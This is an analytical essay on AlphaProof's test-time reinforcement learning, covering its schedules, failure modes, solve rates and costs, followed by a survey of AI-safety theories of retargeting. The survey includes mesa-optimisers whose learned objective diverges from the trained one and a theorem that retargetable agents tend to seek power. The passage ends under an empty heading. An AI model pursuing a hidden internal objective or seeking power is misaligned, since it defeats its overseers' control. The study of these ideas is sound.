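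A slower schedule wastes fewer simulations, since a variant that needs 4,100 gets 8,000 under doubling. The network also improves between attempts at a failed statement, while other statements get their turn. Main training runs for weeks, so a failed statement can be retried later with a better network. Test-time RL has days and mainly aims to prove one hard problem, so a steep schedule makes sense. This explanation is an inference from the arithmetic.

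The trust count fits the same reasoning. If it works as it does in NanoProof, a variant keeps its full weight at test time for five attempts, which total 125 + 250 + 500 + 1,000 + 2,000 = 3,875 simulations. Eight attempts under the main-training schedule total about 3,700. AlphaProof would then spend nearly the same effort on a statement in both settings before setting it aside, but would use fewer, longer searches at test time. Fewer attempts also give the matchmaker less evidence about whether AlphaProof can sometimes prove a variant.

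### Where the loop can fail

The loop can run for days without progress if the network can't prove any useful variants. If every variant is too hard, the store stays empty and the network trains only on the supervised examples, which bring it no closer to proving the target. If a single automatic tactic such as `omega` can prove each variant, the store fills with pairs the network could already produce. The method needs variants of intermediate difficulty, but the language model that writes them has no information about what the network can prove.

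P5 of the 2024 Olympiad shows how a problem's form can make training on its variants less useful. A snail has to cross a board of 2024 rows and 2023 columns with hidden monsters, and the problem is to find how many attempts it needs to be sure of success. Lemmata reports that DeepMind's team took more than a day to state this in Lean. The statement has to define an attempt, the snail's knowledge of the monsters, and a strategy that turns past attempts and knowledge into the next attempt. A variant with a smaller board keeps all of these definitions, so it probably keeps much of the difficulty. Brute force might solve a variant with a tiny board, but that proof would help little with 2023 columns.

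Variants can also be provable without using the idea needed to prove the target. P2 asks for which positive integers a and b the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a stays constant from some n on. The only answer is a = b = 1, and the key to the proof is to look at remainders after division by ab + 1. To test how much depends on this step, Lemmata gave it as a hint to o4-mini-high, a reasoning model from OpenAI. The model had failed in about a dozen tries without the hint, but wrote a valid informal proof with it.

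In the variant of P2 with a = b, both numbers are aⁿ + a, so their greatest common divisor is also aⁿ + a, which grows without bound as n increases unless a = 1. This one-line proof is complete and does not use ab + 1.

The variant with b = 1 is more useful. It concerns the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + 1 and a + 1, which is a + 1 when n is odd and at most 2 when n is even, so it can stay constant only for a = 1. The proof uses a + 1, which is ab + 1 with b = 1. A network trained on this variant has worked with a special case of the number it needs, though it must still find the general form.

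The published matchmaker settings don't distinguish these two variants by how useful they are for the target. The weights depend on how often AlphaProof has succeeded on a statement, not on whether its proof helps elsewhere. A variant with mixed results can therefore keep its full weight for a long time even if it leads away from the target. Using many variants gives some protection, because one of them is more likely to contain the key step, but it also leaves less computation for each.

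Forgetting is another risk, though a narrower one than it would be for a general system. The adapted network is used for only one target problem, so it does no harm if a run on a number theory problem makes the network worse at integrals. Forgetting is harmful when the network loses a tactic that the target needs and the variants don't, and nobody knows in advance which tactics those are. The supervised examples protect old skills whether or not the target needs them. Reserving a quarter of the examples for old material also makes the network learn from new proofs more slowly.

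## How much does training on each problem add, and what does it cost?

Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on two sets of past competition problems, with search alone and with test-time RL. A table in their supplement gives the share of problems it solved in each subject at four computing budgets. Test-time RL solved the largest share in seven of the eight subject groups, but it also had at least a hundred times as much computing time as the longest search, so the table doesn't show how much of the improvement came from learning.

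### Past Olympiad and Putnam problems

The Olympiad set, formal-imo, consists of past contest problems written in Lean. According to Google's *The formal-imo benchmark*, the company's staff wrote some of the statements and adapted others from MiniF2F and Mathlib's archive. The results cover algebra, combinatorics and number theory, the subjects AlphaProof handled at the 2024 contest.

The formal-imo and Putnam statements already include any answer that the original problem requires solvers to find. At the contest, Gemini had to guess such answers. For example, one 2016 Putnam problem is to find the value of an integral, but the Lean version is only to prove that the integral equals 3π/8. The solve rates therefore don't measure the ability to find the answer, which can be a large part of the difficulty.

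The Putnam set, putnam-test, comes from PutnamBench, a public collection that grew from 660 to 672 problems after the 2025 contest, according to Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover*. The supplement doesn't give the number of problems in putnam-test, but the smallest groups that fit the test-time RL rates are 56 problems in analysis, 39 in algebra, 33 in number theory, 20 in geometry and 18 in linear algebra. In groups of this size, a single problem changes the rate by two to six percentage points.

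The rates were also measured with particular versions of Lean and its library. A reader who copied one of the Putnam proofs from the supplement got an error because a tactic it used had since changed. Wieser referred him to the earliest version of the formal-imo files, which records the Lean version the team used.

### Solve rates at four budgets

The two smaller budgets are for search with fixed weights, and the two larger ones are for test-time RL. All four are per problem.

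| Subject | Search, 2 TPU-minutes | Search, 12 TPU-hours | Test-time RL, 50 TPU-days | Test-time RL, 500 TPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad algebra | 44.8% | 53.1% | 67.9% | 72.6% |
| Olympiad number theory | 38.6% | 61.3% | 70.3% | 75.7% |
| Olympiad combinatorics | 11.2% | 13.5% | 17.6% | 20.3% |
| Putnam algebra | 26.9% | 41.2% | 48.7% | 61.5% |
| Putnam analysis | 40.1% | 43.0% | 51.8% | 64.3% |
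| Putnam geometry | 4.3% | 39.5% | 30.0% | 35.0% |
| Putnam linear algebra | 16.5% | 16.7% | 27.8% | 38.9% |
| Putnam number theory | 27.2% | 39.5% | 57.6% | 66.7% |

In Olympiad number theory, the longer search added 22.7 points and the first stage of test-time RL added 9.0. In algebra, the longer search added 8.3 points and test-time RL added 14.8. The two subjects differ partly because the longer search left fewer number theory problems to solve. As a share of the problems still unsolved after 12 TPU-hours, the net gain from 50 TPU-days of test-time RL was 32% in algebra, 23% in number theory and 5% in combinatorics.

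The supplement doesn't explain why the two subjects differ. Number theory proofs may often come down to checking many cases, which a longer search can work through. An Olympiad inequality may instead depend on one unusual tactic, like the list of cubes that AlphaProof gave to `nlinarith` in its 2020 proof, which training on variants is more likely to supply than a longer search. This is a guess, and the Putnam results don't support it well, because on those problems algebra gained more from the longer search and number theory gained more from the first stage of test-time RL.

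The last two columns show test-time RL at two budgets. Going from 50 to 500 TPU-days added 2.7 to 5.4 points in the Olympiad subjects, but 9 to 13 points in every Putnam subject except geometry. In Putnam algebra and analysis, this tenfold increase added more than the hundredfold increase before it, so returns there had not begun to shrink at 500 TPU-days.

### Learning or more computation?

Fifty TPU-days is 1,200 TPU-hours, or 100 times the longest search in the table. With the same budget and no training, DeepMind's team could have run that search 100 times on each problem, with different random choices each time. That might have helped a great deal. If a single 12-hour search has a 2% chance of finding a proof, 100 independent searches have an 87% chance.

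Luck seems to play a part in whether a search succeeds. If the Putnam geometry group has 20 problems, a search rate of 4.3% is 0.86 of a problem, which is impossible in a single run. The search rates are therefore probably averages over several runs, and some problems must have been solved in one run and missed in another. An average doesn't show how many problems AlphaProof solved in at least one run, which is closer to what someone who can run a hundred searches would want to know.

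A fair test would give search alone 50 or 500 TPU-days per problem. The supplement includes no such result, and neither does *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026), a later Google DeepMind paper that uses AlphaProof only in its search mode.

A rough substitute is to extend the search results. Going from 2 TPU-minutes to 12 TPU-hours multiplies the compute by 360, or about 2.56 factors of ten. If search kept gaining the same number of points from each further factor of ten, its rates at 50 TPU-days would compare with test-time RL as follows (Putnam geometry is left out because its numbers are doubtful):

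| Subject | Search, extended to 50 TPU-days | Test-time RL, 50 TPU-days |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad algebra | 59.6% | 67.9% |
| Olympiad number theory | 79.1% | 70.3% |
| Olympiad combinatorics | 15.3% | 17.6% |
| Putnam algebra | 52.4% | 48.7% |
| Putnam analysis | 45.3% | 51.8% |
| Putnam linear algebra | 16.9% | 27.8% |
| Putnam number theory | 49.1% | 57.6% |

Test-time RL beats the estimate in five of the seven subjects, and in four of those by more than six points. It does worse than the estimate in Olympiad number theory and Putnam algebra, the two subjects where the longer search had gained the most.

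The straight-line estimate probably overstates how well search would do. Gains usually shrink as the easier problems run out, and for Olympiad number theory the same line would reach 88% at 500 TPU-days, which is hard to believe when the last tenfold increase in test-time RL added only 5.4 points. But the estimate could also be too low, because many separate searches may do better than one long one, as Rute wrote in 2024 that several search trees were known to beat a single giant tree. On balance, the results suggest that learning adds some real benefit, but they aren't enough to tell how much.

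Rute expected that learning would be the better approach once a system spends hours or days on one problem, and he hoped the AlphaProof paper would include ablations, experiments that remove one component to measure what it contributes. He also reported a remark by Kohli that earlier approaches couldn't solve the Olympiad problems even with months of computing. Kohli was comparing AlphaProof with weaker provers, so his remark doesn't show how far AlphaProof's own network would have got with months of search.

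Outside AlphaProof, *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) presents TTT-Discover, which trains a model on one scientific problem. It reports that TTT-Discover clearly outperformed a rival method, ThetaEvolve, with the same model and compute budget. But ThetaEvolve also learns during the problem, so the result favours one way of learning over another and doesn't show how either would compare with search alone.

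### Two results that don't fit

In Putnam geometry, AlphaProof solved 39.5% of the problems with 12 TPU-hours of search and 30.0% with 50 TPU-days of test-time RL. The group has 20 problems, so the number solved fell from about eight to six, which could be due to chance or forgetting.

A simpler explanation is a copying error. The figure 39.5% also appears in the same row for Putnam number theory, and the jump from 4.3% to 39.5% is by far the largest in the table. If the true geometry rate after 12 TPU-hours were between 4.3% and 30.0%, there would be no fall. DeepMind would have to confirm whether the figure is an error.

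If the figure is right, the team ran test-time RL separately and didn't add its successes to those of the search. When AlphaProof trains only on problems that search failed to solve, test-time RL can't lower the number of solved problems, and the combined rate could be somewhat higher than the rate in the table.

The other puzzle is why one of the paper's figures marks P2 of the 2024 Olympiad as unsolved when another shows AlphaProof's complete proof of it. A reader asked about this in Wieser's forum thread in February 2026, but nobody had answered when the forum archived the thread two days later. The first figure may show a benchmark run with a smaller budget than AlphaProof had during the contest, but that is only a guess. The proof is not in doubt, since it earned full marks in 2024.

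### The price of one problem

Tsoukalas and colleagues report that their use of AlphaProof took about 27.5 TPU-hours and cost about $60 per problem, or $2.18 per TPU-hour. At that rate, a 2-minute search costs 7 cents, a 12-hour search costs $26, and test-time RL costs about $2,600 per problem at the smaller budget and $26,000 at the larger one. These figures use 2026 prices for one type of chip, and a run that finds a proof early costs less.

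The larger budget is also hard to use quickly. Fitting 500 TPU-days into three days, the longest AlphaProof took on a contest problem, requires about 170 chips.

Test-time RL requires new compute for every problem, while translating problems into Lean and main training are done once and help with every later problem. Kripner and Straka list AlphaProof's reported compute as 100,000 TPU-days for the translation and 80,000 for main training. Running test-time RL on 160 problems at the full budget uses as much compute as main training.

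The last few successes are especially expensive. The success rates on Olympiad combinatorics are consistent with 13 of 74 problems solved at 50 TPU-days per problem and 15 at 500. If those counts are right, runs on the 59 unsolved problems each used an extra 450 TPU-days. The larger budget therefore added two proofs and 26,550 TPU-days of failed runs, which cost about $1.4 million.

Most university groups work at a smaller scale. Kripner and Straka used the equivalent of about five TPU-days of computation in total, by their own conversion rates, to build and test NanoProof. That is a tenth of what AlphaProof uses on one problem at the smaller test-time RL budget. NanoProof solved 50.8% of the MiniF2F test problems, but Kripner and Straka say it isn't strong enough for Olympiad or PutnamBench problems.

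A mathematician with a grant might well pay $2,600, or even $26,000, for a proof of an important conjecture. But a failed run costs the full amount, and outsiders can't rent chips and run AlphaProof themselves because DeepMind has released neither the code nor the training data.

Tsoukalas and colleagues at DeepMind switched test-time RL off because they preferred to use the compute for the language model that directed the work, and they typically limited AlphaProof to 400 simulations per subgoal. Their whole system cost a few hundred dollars per open problem. Logical Intelligence claims that its own prover costs an average of $54 per solved problem on PutnamBench.

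### Why combinatorics stayed hard

As AlphaProof's compute per problem rose 360,000-fold between the first and last columns of the table, the share of unsolved Olympiad problems fell from 61.4% to 24.3% in number theory, but only from 88.8% to 79.7% in combinatorics. Its failures on the two combinatorics problems in 2024, P3 and P5, were therefore unsurprising, since a system that misses four out of five combinatorics problems will miss both of two typical ones about 64% of the time.

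The low starting rate is only part of the explanation. It matters because test-time RL needs variants that the network can already prove or nearly prove. But AlphaProof started almost as low in Putnam linear algebra, at 16.7%, and test-time RL more than doubled that rate. The linear algebra group is small, so that was four more problems, but combinatorics gained only about five in a group four times as large.

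How combinatorics problems are stated in Lean may matter more. Algebra problems usually concern real numbers or polynomials, and Mathlib has many theorems about these. Combinatorics problems tend to involve objects defined just for that problem. Google illustrates this with an invented problem that calls certain numbers "Surprising". The Lean statement introduces `Surprising` as an unknown property, with an assumption that specifies when a number has it. Mathlib has no theorems about this property, so the network has to prove facts about it during the proof.

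The same guide shows two ways to state a problem about 12 users with scores, treating the users either as an abstract set with 12 members or as the numbers from 0 to 11. The versions are mathematically equivalent, but they give the search different proof states, and a tactic that works on one may fail on the other.

AlphaProof does better when it can turn a combinatorics problem into algebra. The supplement includes its proof of a 2002 Putnam problem, which is to show that among any five points on a sphere, some four lie in the same closed hemisphere. The usual argument draws a great circle through two of the points. At least two of the other three must lie on the same side of it, which makes four with the two on the circle. AlphaProof found an algebraic form of this argument. It used a matrix with determinant zero to find a vector perpendicular to two of the points, then checked the signs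 of three sums to see which side the remaining points lie on. With five points, a few cases cover every possibility. P5 has 2023 columns and a snail that learns from each attempt, so it can't be reduced to a few cases in this way.

Combinatorics can still be done in Lean. Tsoukalas and colleagues name it among the areas where their system succeeded, and one of the open problems it solved concerns van der Waerden numbers, which measure how far one can colour the whole numbers before a regular pattern becomes unavoidable. A language model planned that proof. When the team ran AlphaProof's search alone on the nine Erdős problems that the full system had solved, it proved none of them. They didn't try test-time RL on those problems, so nobody knows whether training on variants would have made up for the lack of a plan.

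## What does it mean to say that a system can be retargeted?

When a driver types a new address into a route planner, the same program finds the way to a different place. AlphaProof's search with fixed weights works similarly, with a theorem statement in place of the address. Test-time RL is harder to classify because it also changes the network's weights. Whether that counts as one system with a new target depends on what "retarget" means, and AI safety researchers have used the idea in several ways. It matters to them because people might be able to redirect a capable system, and because training might give it a goal that nobody chose.

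### A small change to a working system

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint (2020) looks for one description that fits both a program minimising a function and a team building a house. He calls a physical system an optimising system if it moves towards a small set of target states from a much larger set of starting states, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it on the way. A room with a heater and a thermostat set to 20 degrees fits this description. Whether the room starts at 10 or 17, it ends up near 20, and it returns there after someone opens a window.

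Flint's first example is a short program that finds the square root of two. It starts with a guess x and repeatedly moves x a little way down the slope of (x² − 2)², which is 4x(x² − 2). If someone overwrites x while the program is running, the next steps bring it back towards 1.414. Flint says that the first guess can be any number, but from a negative guess the program settles at −1.414, and from a guess of 100 its steps overshoot by more and more. This fits his wider point that the set of workable starting states is always limited.

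If the number subtracted in the slope formula is changed from 2 to 3, the program still corrects itself after a disturbance, but it now heads for the square root of three. Flint calls a system retargetable if a microscopic physical change can give it a new set of target states while it remains an optimising system. His example is a robot that moves a vase to a particular spot, where changing a few memory registers would make it move the vase to a different spot. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley isn't retargetable, since no microscopic change makes it roll somewhere else. A tree is an intermediate case, because growing leaves of a different shape would require the same genetic change in all of its cells at once.

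A microscopic change is physically small, but it can still be hard to find. Many tiny changes to a robot's memory would break it, as Flint points out, so retargeting it requires knowing which registers hold the destination. The problem is worse for neural networks, because their weights are stored as electrical charges. Rewriting all of them is still a physically tiny change, even if computing the new values took weeks. Flint's vase example involves a small number of microscopic changes, which might rule out rewriting three billion weights, but his definition doesn't limit the number.

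A critical review posted under the essay argues that the definition leaves out learning. The reviewer says an agent can steer many different worlds towards a goal without knowing in advance which one it is in. Bacteria and runaway global warming also move towards particular outcomes, and the reviewer thinks a concept that covers both them and AI is too broad to help in thinking about AI risk. Flint had already treated goal-directed agents as a narrower class than optimising systems, but the reviewer complains that he never explained the difference. The criticism has some force for retargeting, because Flint's definition doesn't separate changing a system's goal from changing its information about the world. If a driver moves to another country, a route planner needs a new map as well as a new address.

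Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposes retargeting as a safety method. He hopes that researchers will one day be able to read a trained network's internal workings. If they found a general search process that takes a target as an input, and an internal concept that matches what they want the system to pursue, such as the user's intentions, they could set the search's target to that concept and leave the rest alone. Wentworth admits that either assumption could fail, and that people would still have to choose the right target. But if the method worked, nobody would need to worry about which target training had produced.

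### Does the skill carry over to the new target?

A route planner can be retargeted if it can recalculate its estimates for a new destination. Many planners rank unfinished routes by the distance covered so far plus an estimate of the distance left. If one route has covered 6 km and ends 5 km from the station in a straight line, and another has covered 4 km and ends 10 km away, the planner extends the first, because 11 is less than 14. If the driver changes the destination to the airport, the planner recalculates the straight-line distances from the map and carries on. A different planner might have learned from past trips how long the drive to the station takes from every junction. It would search faster, because its estimates allow for traffic and rivers, but those estimates would not help it find the airport.

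The main objection in the comments on Wentworth's post was that an efficient search relies heavily on estimates tuned to a single goal, so changing the goal would not be enough. Wentworth replied that a system can produce estimates automatically by dropping some of a problem's constraints. In a maze, for example, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance, which works as an estimate for any start and finish. He expected many useful estimates to depend on the surroundings rather than the goal.

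A second commenter was not convinced, and gave the chess program Stockfish as an example. Someone could set its search to end up with as many pawns as possible instead of winning, but its evaluation of which positions are winning and its tables of solved endgames would be no help. Building replacements would probably take a separate learning process. One reply in the thread was that the systems that matter most for safety will be those that generalise well. Another was that a retargeted system could be less good at its new goal and still be good enough.

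The two sides are partly using different standards. In his conclusion, Flint describes retargeting as producing an "equally robust" optimising system, while some of Wentworth's defenders would accept a less robust one. Stockfish with a new target and its old estimates meets the weaker standard but probably not Flint's.

Wentworth also cited a colleague who, over a couple of years, had been asked to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, build a prototype office and ship books abroad by Christmas, among many other jobs. Wentworth took this as evidence that the brain has a search process that accepts new targets all the time. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because people also learn while they do an unfamiliar job, and we can't tell from the list how much of the colleague's success came from learning.

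Retargeting is more complicated when a system sets its own subgoals, because its search then has several targets at once. A planner for a long trip, for example, may first look for a way to the motorway. Wentworth would change only the outermost target, which here is the final destination, and let the system choose the rest. The first commenter saw no strong reason why that would fail in a system built this way, but still expected trained systems to depend more on specialised knowledge and less on search.

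### A parameter for the agent or for its training

Retargetability gets a mathematical definition from Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They wanted to show that many ways of making decisions lead to similar behaviour under most goals, especially staying alive and keeping options open. Their simplest version compares two sets of outcomes, A and B:

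```text
f is retargetable from A to B if there is one rearrangement φ
such that, for every parameter setting θ:

    if  f(A | θ) > f(B | θ),  then  f(B | φ·θ) > f(A | φ·θ)
```

Here θ is a setting of the decision-maker, such as a list of how much each outcome is worth, and f(A | θ) is the probability that the decision-maker ends up with an outcome in A under that setting. The rearrangement φ shuffles the entries of θ, and it must turn any setting that makes A more likely than B into one that makes B more likely than A.

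Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with a simplified game of Pac-Man that can end in three ways: a ghost kills the player, or the player gets a cherry or an apple. Let A contain only the ghost and B the two fruits. If the ghost is worth 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0, a player who maximises value goes to the ghost. Swapping the values of the ghost and the cherry sends the player to the cherry. The same three numbers can be assigned to the outcomes in six ways:

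| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

The player survives in four of the six cases. Turner and Tadepalli prove the general version. If n suitable shuffles each turn every setting that favours A into one that favours B, and no two results coincide, then at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A. Here n is two, because there is one shuffle for each fruit. They say that retargetable decision-makers tend to "seek power" in this sense, since a living player has more options than a dead one.

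The definition applies in one direction, so the player is retargetable from the ghost to the fruit but not back, because no single shuffle can turn four settings into two. A player who always picks the ghost is not retargetable, as one would expect. But a player who picks one of the three endings at random, whatever they are worth, is retargetable, because such a player never favours the ghost over the fruit and so meets the condition automatically. The definition works for the theorem, but it's a poor test of whether anyone can give a system a target, since it includes a system that ignores its settings.

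The definition does not specify what kind of thing f is. In the Pac-Man example, θ is a list of values that the player uses to choose its actions, so the parameter belongs to the agent. In Turner and Tadepalli's other main example, the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, θ is the reward that a training process uses to produce a player, and the trained player never uses it. For this example, they write that "retargetability is a property of the policy training process", where a policy is the trained rule for choosing actions.

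Suppose training with one reward setting produces a player that stays in the first room, where there is a key. Swapping the rewards for keys and swords can then make training produce a player that leaves to look for a sword, but only if the training process is good enough to discover the other rooms. DQN, an algorithm DeepMind published in 2015, can't learn to leave the first room under any of the rewards Turner and Tadepalli consider, so nobody can retarget it to do so. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores better, probably can be retargeted. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that stronger algorithms will generally be more retargetable. This is compatible with the Stockfish objection, despite a slight tension, because that objection is about strong finished programs rather than strong training methods.

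### The optimiser that trains and the optimiser it produces

Changing the reward and training again gives a different player, but not necessarily one that pursues the reward. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) calls a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs, plans or the like for those that score well on an objective it represents internally. A training algorithm is an optimiser because it searches for good weights, but the network it produces may or may not be one. A bottle cap, for example, is not an optimiser, because it does no searching, even though a designer optimised its shape to keep water in the bottle.

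If the trained network does search, there are two optimisers with two objectives. Hubinger and colleagues call the training algorithm the base optimiser and the network a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word for below. Their summary of the relation between the two objectives, O_base and O_mesa, takes two lines:

```text
θ*  = argmax over θ of  E[ O_base(π_θ) ]
π_θ = argmax over π of  E[ O_mesa(π | θ) ]
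```

On the first line, training picks the weights θ whose behaviour π_θ scores best on the base objective. On the second, the network picks the behaviour that scores best on its own objective, which its weights determine. Training scores the behaviour and not O_mesa directly, so the two objectives can differ in ways that training didn't expose.

Their example is a maze in which the training algorithm rewards a network for reaching a door, and every door is red. A network that heads for doors and a network that heads for anything red get the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, the second network fails. Changing the reward at that point would not affect either network, because a trained network no longer depends on the base objective. Retargeting either one would require training it again or, as Wentworth proposed, finding its internal objective and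 changing that directly.

Hubinger and colleagues also ask why training would produce a searching network when it could produce one with good fixed habits. They offer a toy model of how much optimisation goes into each situation:

```text
optimisation per situation = (P − f(x)) / N + x
```

P is the total optimisation that training performs, N is the number of different situations the network has to handle, and x is the optimisation that the network itself performs in each situation. The term f(x) is the part of P that training uses to make the network capable of this. If f(x) is 5x, each unit of x takes 5/N from the training optimisation available per situation and adds 1, so an internal search is worthwhile once N is greater than five. A network that gives directions to three depots can memorise the routes, but one that has to reach every address in a country would do better to search.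 The model assumes that every situation needs a completely separate solution, which Hubinger and colleagues themselves call a questionable assumption.

A thermostat isn't an optimiser under Hubinger and colleagues' definition because it doesn't search through plans, but the heated room as a whole is an optimising system under Flint's. Hubinger and colleagues' definition is hard to apply because it depends on the algorithm inside the system rather than the system's behaviour, and the inside of a large network is difficult to read. They concede that no general and precise definition of an optimiser exists, and they say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for the coherent pursuit of a goal.

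### Does retraining count as adapting?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) tries to avoid this difficulty by relying on experiments instead of inspection. It focuses less on changing a system's target than on identifying which parts of a system are agents and what their goals are. It defines an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. For example, a firm that sets prices to make a profit would set them differently if customers became more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay as it is if the pipe got wider.

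"Discovering Agents" gives the example of a mouse on three squares of ice. The mouse starts in the middle and steps left or right, but one time in four it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90%. If the mouse steps right, it gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and if it steps left, 30%. If the cheese is moved so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse can learn this over many trials, it will start to step left. It will also start to step left if the cheese is still usually on the right but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually slips the wrong way, because stepping left is then the best way to end up on the right.

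This also gives a test for what the mouse is after. If the experimenters hand out the cheese wherever the mouse ends up, the mouse has no reason to respond to changes in the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn tests like these into an algorithm that labels the decisions and goals in a causal diagram, and they prove it correct under certain assumptions, including that agents always choose their best option.

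If the cheese moves in a single trial after the mouse has settled into a habit, the mouse has no chance to adapt, so its failure to adapt doesn't show that it lacks agency. Kenton and colleagues therefore distinguish interventions made before a system settles on its way of acting from those made afterwards. Only the earlier interventions can show that a system is an agent, and the system needs some way to find out about them. People are easy to test because we can tell them about the change.

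If someone replaced a thermostat's heater with a device that cools the room, the thermostat would keep switching it on whenever the room was too cold, making the room even colder. The thermostat by itself is therefore not an agent. If its designers had known about the cooling device, however, they would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They treat reinforcement learning the same way. A frozen policy generally isn't an agent, because it won't adjust when its actions start having different effects, but the training process is one, because training in the changed environment would produce a different policy.

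So retraining counts as adapting, provided that the training process is part of the system under discussion. This may make agents too easy to find, since a bottle cap together with its designer would also qualify. Kenton and colleagues accept the general point and see it as an insight, arguing that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. They also call a choice of variables a frame, and say that what counts as a decision depends on the frame. In one of their examples, a common training set-up has one component that acts and another that estimates how good each action is. A detailed diagram of it shows two agents with different goals, a coarser diagram shows only one, and both diagrams are accurate.

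Retargeting a system means changing its goal, even if the world stays the same, whereas testing whether it adapts means changing the world while keeping its goal fixed. Turning the thermostat's dial from 20 to 22 degrees retargets it, but it can't adapt to a heater that cools the room. The mouse adapts to changes in the ice and the cheese, but the example includes no way to make it prefer something other than cheese.

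### Four points of disagreement

The word "target" has a different meaning in each of these works, and so do the other parts of the claim that a system can be retargeted:

| Source | What is the target? | What change sets it? | How large may the change be? | What belongs to the system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flint | A set of physical states | A physical alteration | Microscopic | Everything involved, including what the system acts on |
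| Wentworth | The concept that guides an internal search | Setting the search's input, or rewiring it | Small enough to leave the search itself intact | The trained network |
| Turner and Tadepalli | The outcomes that the decision-maker favours | Rearranging a parameter | No limit, but one rearrangement has to work for all settings that favour A | Whatever turns the parameter into a decision |
| Hubinger and colleagues | The base objective or the network's own objective | New training, or a change to the network's internals | No limit | A training algorithm and the network it produces |
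| Kenton and colleagues | What the agent's behaviour adapts to bring about | Not specified, since they define agency | Not specified | Whatever the modeller includes |

Flint differs most from Turner and Tadepalli on how large a change can be and still count as retargeting. Flint wouldn't count a change that rebuilt most of the system. Turner and Tadepalli require only the parameter to change, and they don't limit the size of the effects. Swapping two rewards is a trivial edit, but the training that follows may change every weight in the network, so the size of the change depends on whether one measures the edit or its effects.

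Measuring the size of the instruction tracks what a person has to do to get a different result, which is a practical advantage, but it ignores the work needed to carry out the instruction. If "retrain the whole thing for this new goal" counts as a small change because it fits in one sentence, then almost any system whose owner can rebuild it is retargetable. Flint's restriction to microscopic changes excludes some of these cases, but physical size isn't a good measure of work either, as the weights of a neural network show. Computation would be a better measure. A route planner needs about as much computation for a new address as for the old one, whereas a network that has to learn new estimates repeats much of its original training.

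### Retargeting by input and retargeting by training

For systems built on neural networks, the most useful distinction is whether the weights change. In retargeting by input, someone gives the system a different input and the weights stay the same, as when a driver enters an address. In retargeting by training, further training changes the weights until the system pursues the new target. Wentworth's proposal only partly fits these categories. Setting the input of an internal search resembles retargeting by input, but rewiring the search by hand would change the network without training it.

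Whether a system is retargeted by training or by input depends on where we draw its boundary. A delivery firm might have a small network that has learned to give directions to one depot. The network takes the driver's current position as input, but not a destination, so the firm has to retrain it when the depot moves. This is retargeting by training. The firm could then write a program that lets a manager type in a new address and retrains the network overnight on simulated trips there. For the manager, this is retargeting by input.

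The five accounts don't all describe the firm's program the same way. On Flint's definition, the whole arrangement is retargetable, because changing a few characters changes where the vans end up. If the network has only memorised turns and does no search, Wentworth's method would have nothing inside it to adjust. In Turner and Tadepalli's terms, the address is a parameter of the training process, though rearranging values is a clumsy way to describe typing in a new address. For Hubinger and colleagues, the overnight training is the base optimiser, and its objective contains the address even if the network has no objective of its own.

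A closed bridge illustrates the fifth view. During the day, the network keeps sending vans to the bridge, so the network alone isn't an agent in Kenton and colleagues' sense. If the program adds the closure to its simulator, retraining produces a route around the bridge, so the program and network together do adapt.

Where we draw the boundary of the system matters, but it can differ from question to question. An engineer who wants to know why a van went to the bridge on Tuesday should look at the network. Someone who wants to keep the firm's vans from ever going to a certain address should look at the program, because a restriction trained into today's network may not survive tonight's retraining. The two kinds of retargeting also differ in the time and computation they take. A planner that takes an address as input can handle a new destination immediately, while the firm's program needs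 a night of training for each one.

AlphaProof's test-time RL resembles the firm's program, with a theorem statement in place of the address. The difference is that AlphaProof's network also receives the target as input, through the proof state where each search begins.

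## Does training on a problem change AlphaProof's target or only its skill?

After days of test-time RL, the target problem affects AlphaProof's behaviour through its weights as well as through the theorem statement at the root of each search.

### Which parts count as the system?

In AlphaProof's case, deciding what counts as part of the system largely settles the other disagreements between accounts of retargeting. There are three reasonable ways to decide.

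| What belongs to the system | Target | Change that sets it | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proof network alone | A useful next tactic for the proof state it receives | A different proof state | A few lines of text |
| The network and its search, with fixed weights | A proof of the theorem statement that Lean accepts | A different theorem statement | A few lines of text |
| The whole system, including the test-time loop | A proof of the theorem statement that Lean accepts | A different theorem statement | A few lines of text, then up to 500 TPU-days of computation |

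The proof network alone hardly has a target. It receives a proof state, outputs a tactic and an estimate of the remaining steps, and stops, with no feedback on whether the tactic worked. Flint's optimising systems get back on course after a disturbance, but the network takes no further action after its output that could correct its course.

The network and the search together do meet Flint's definition. If someone deleted half of the search tree, later simulations would regrow it from the same theorem statement. The network and search would not recover from damage to the weights, because the weights are fixed. The whole system would probably recover from moderate damage to them, because the test-time loop keeps training the network on stored proofs and supervised examples.

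The whole system also does better on Kenton and colleagues' test of agency, which is whether a system would adapt if its actions had different effects. Lean has changed at least one tactic that AlphaProof used in a published proof. With fixed weights, the network would keep proposing the old form, and the search could only discard it and try other proposals. With the loop running, successful proofs would contain only tactics that work in the new version, and training on them would shift the network's proposals. AlphaProof would then adapt to the change in Lean while its target stayed the same.

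### The case that only skill changes

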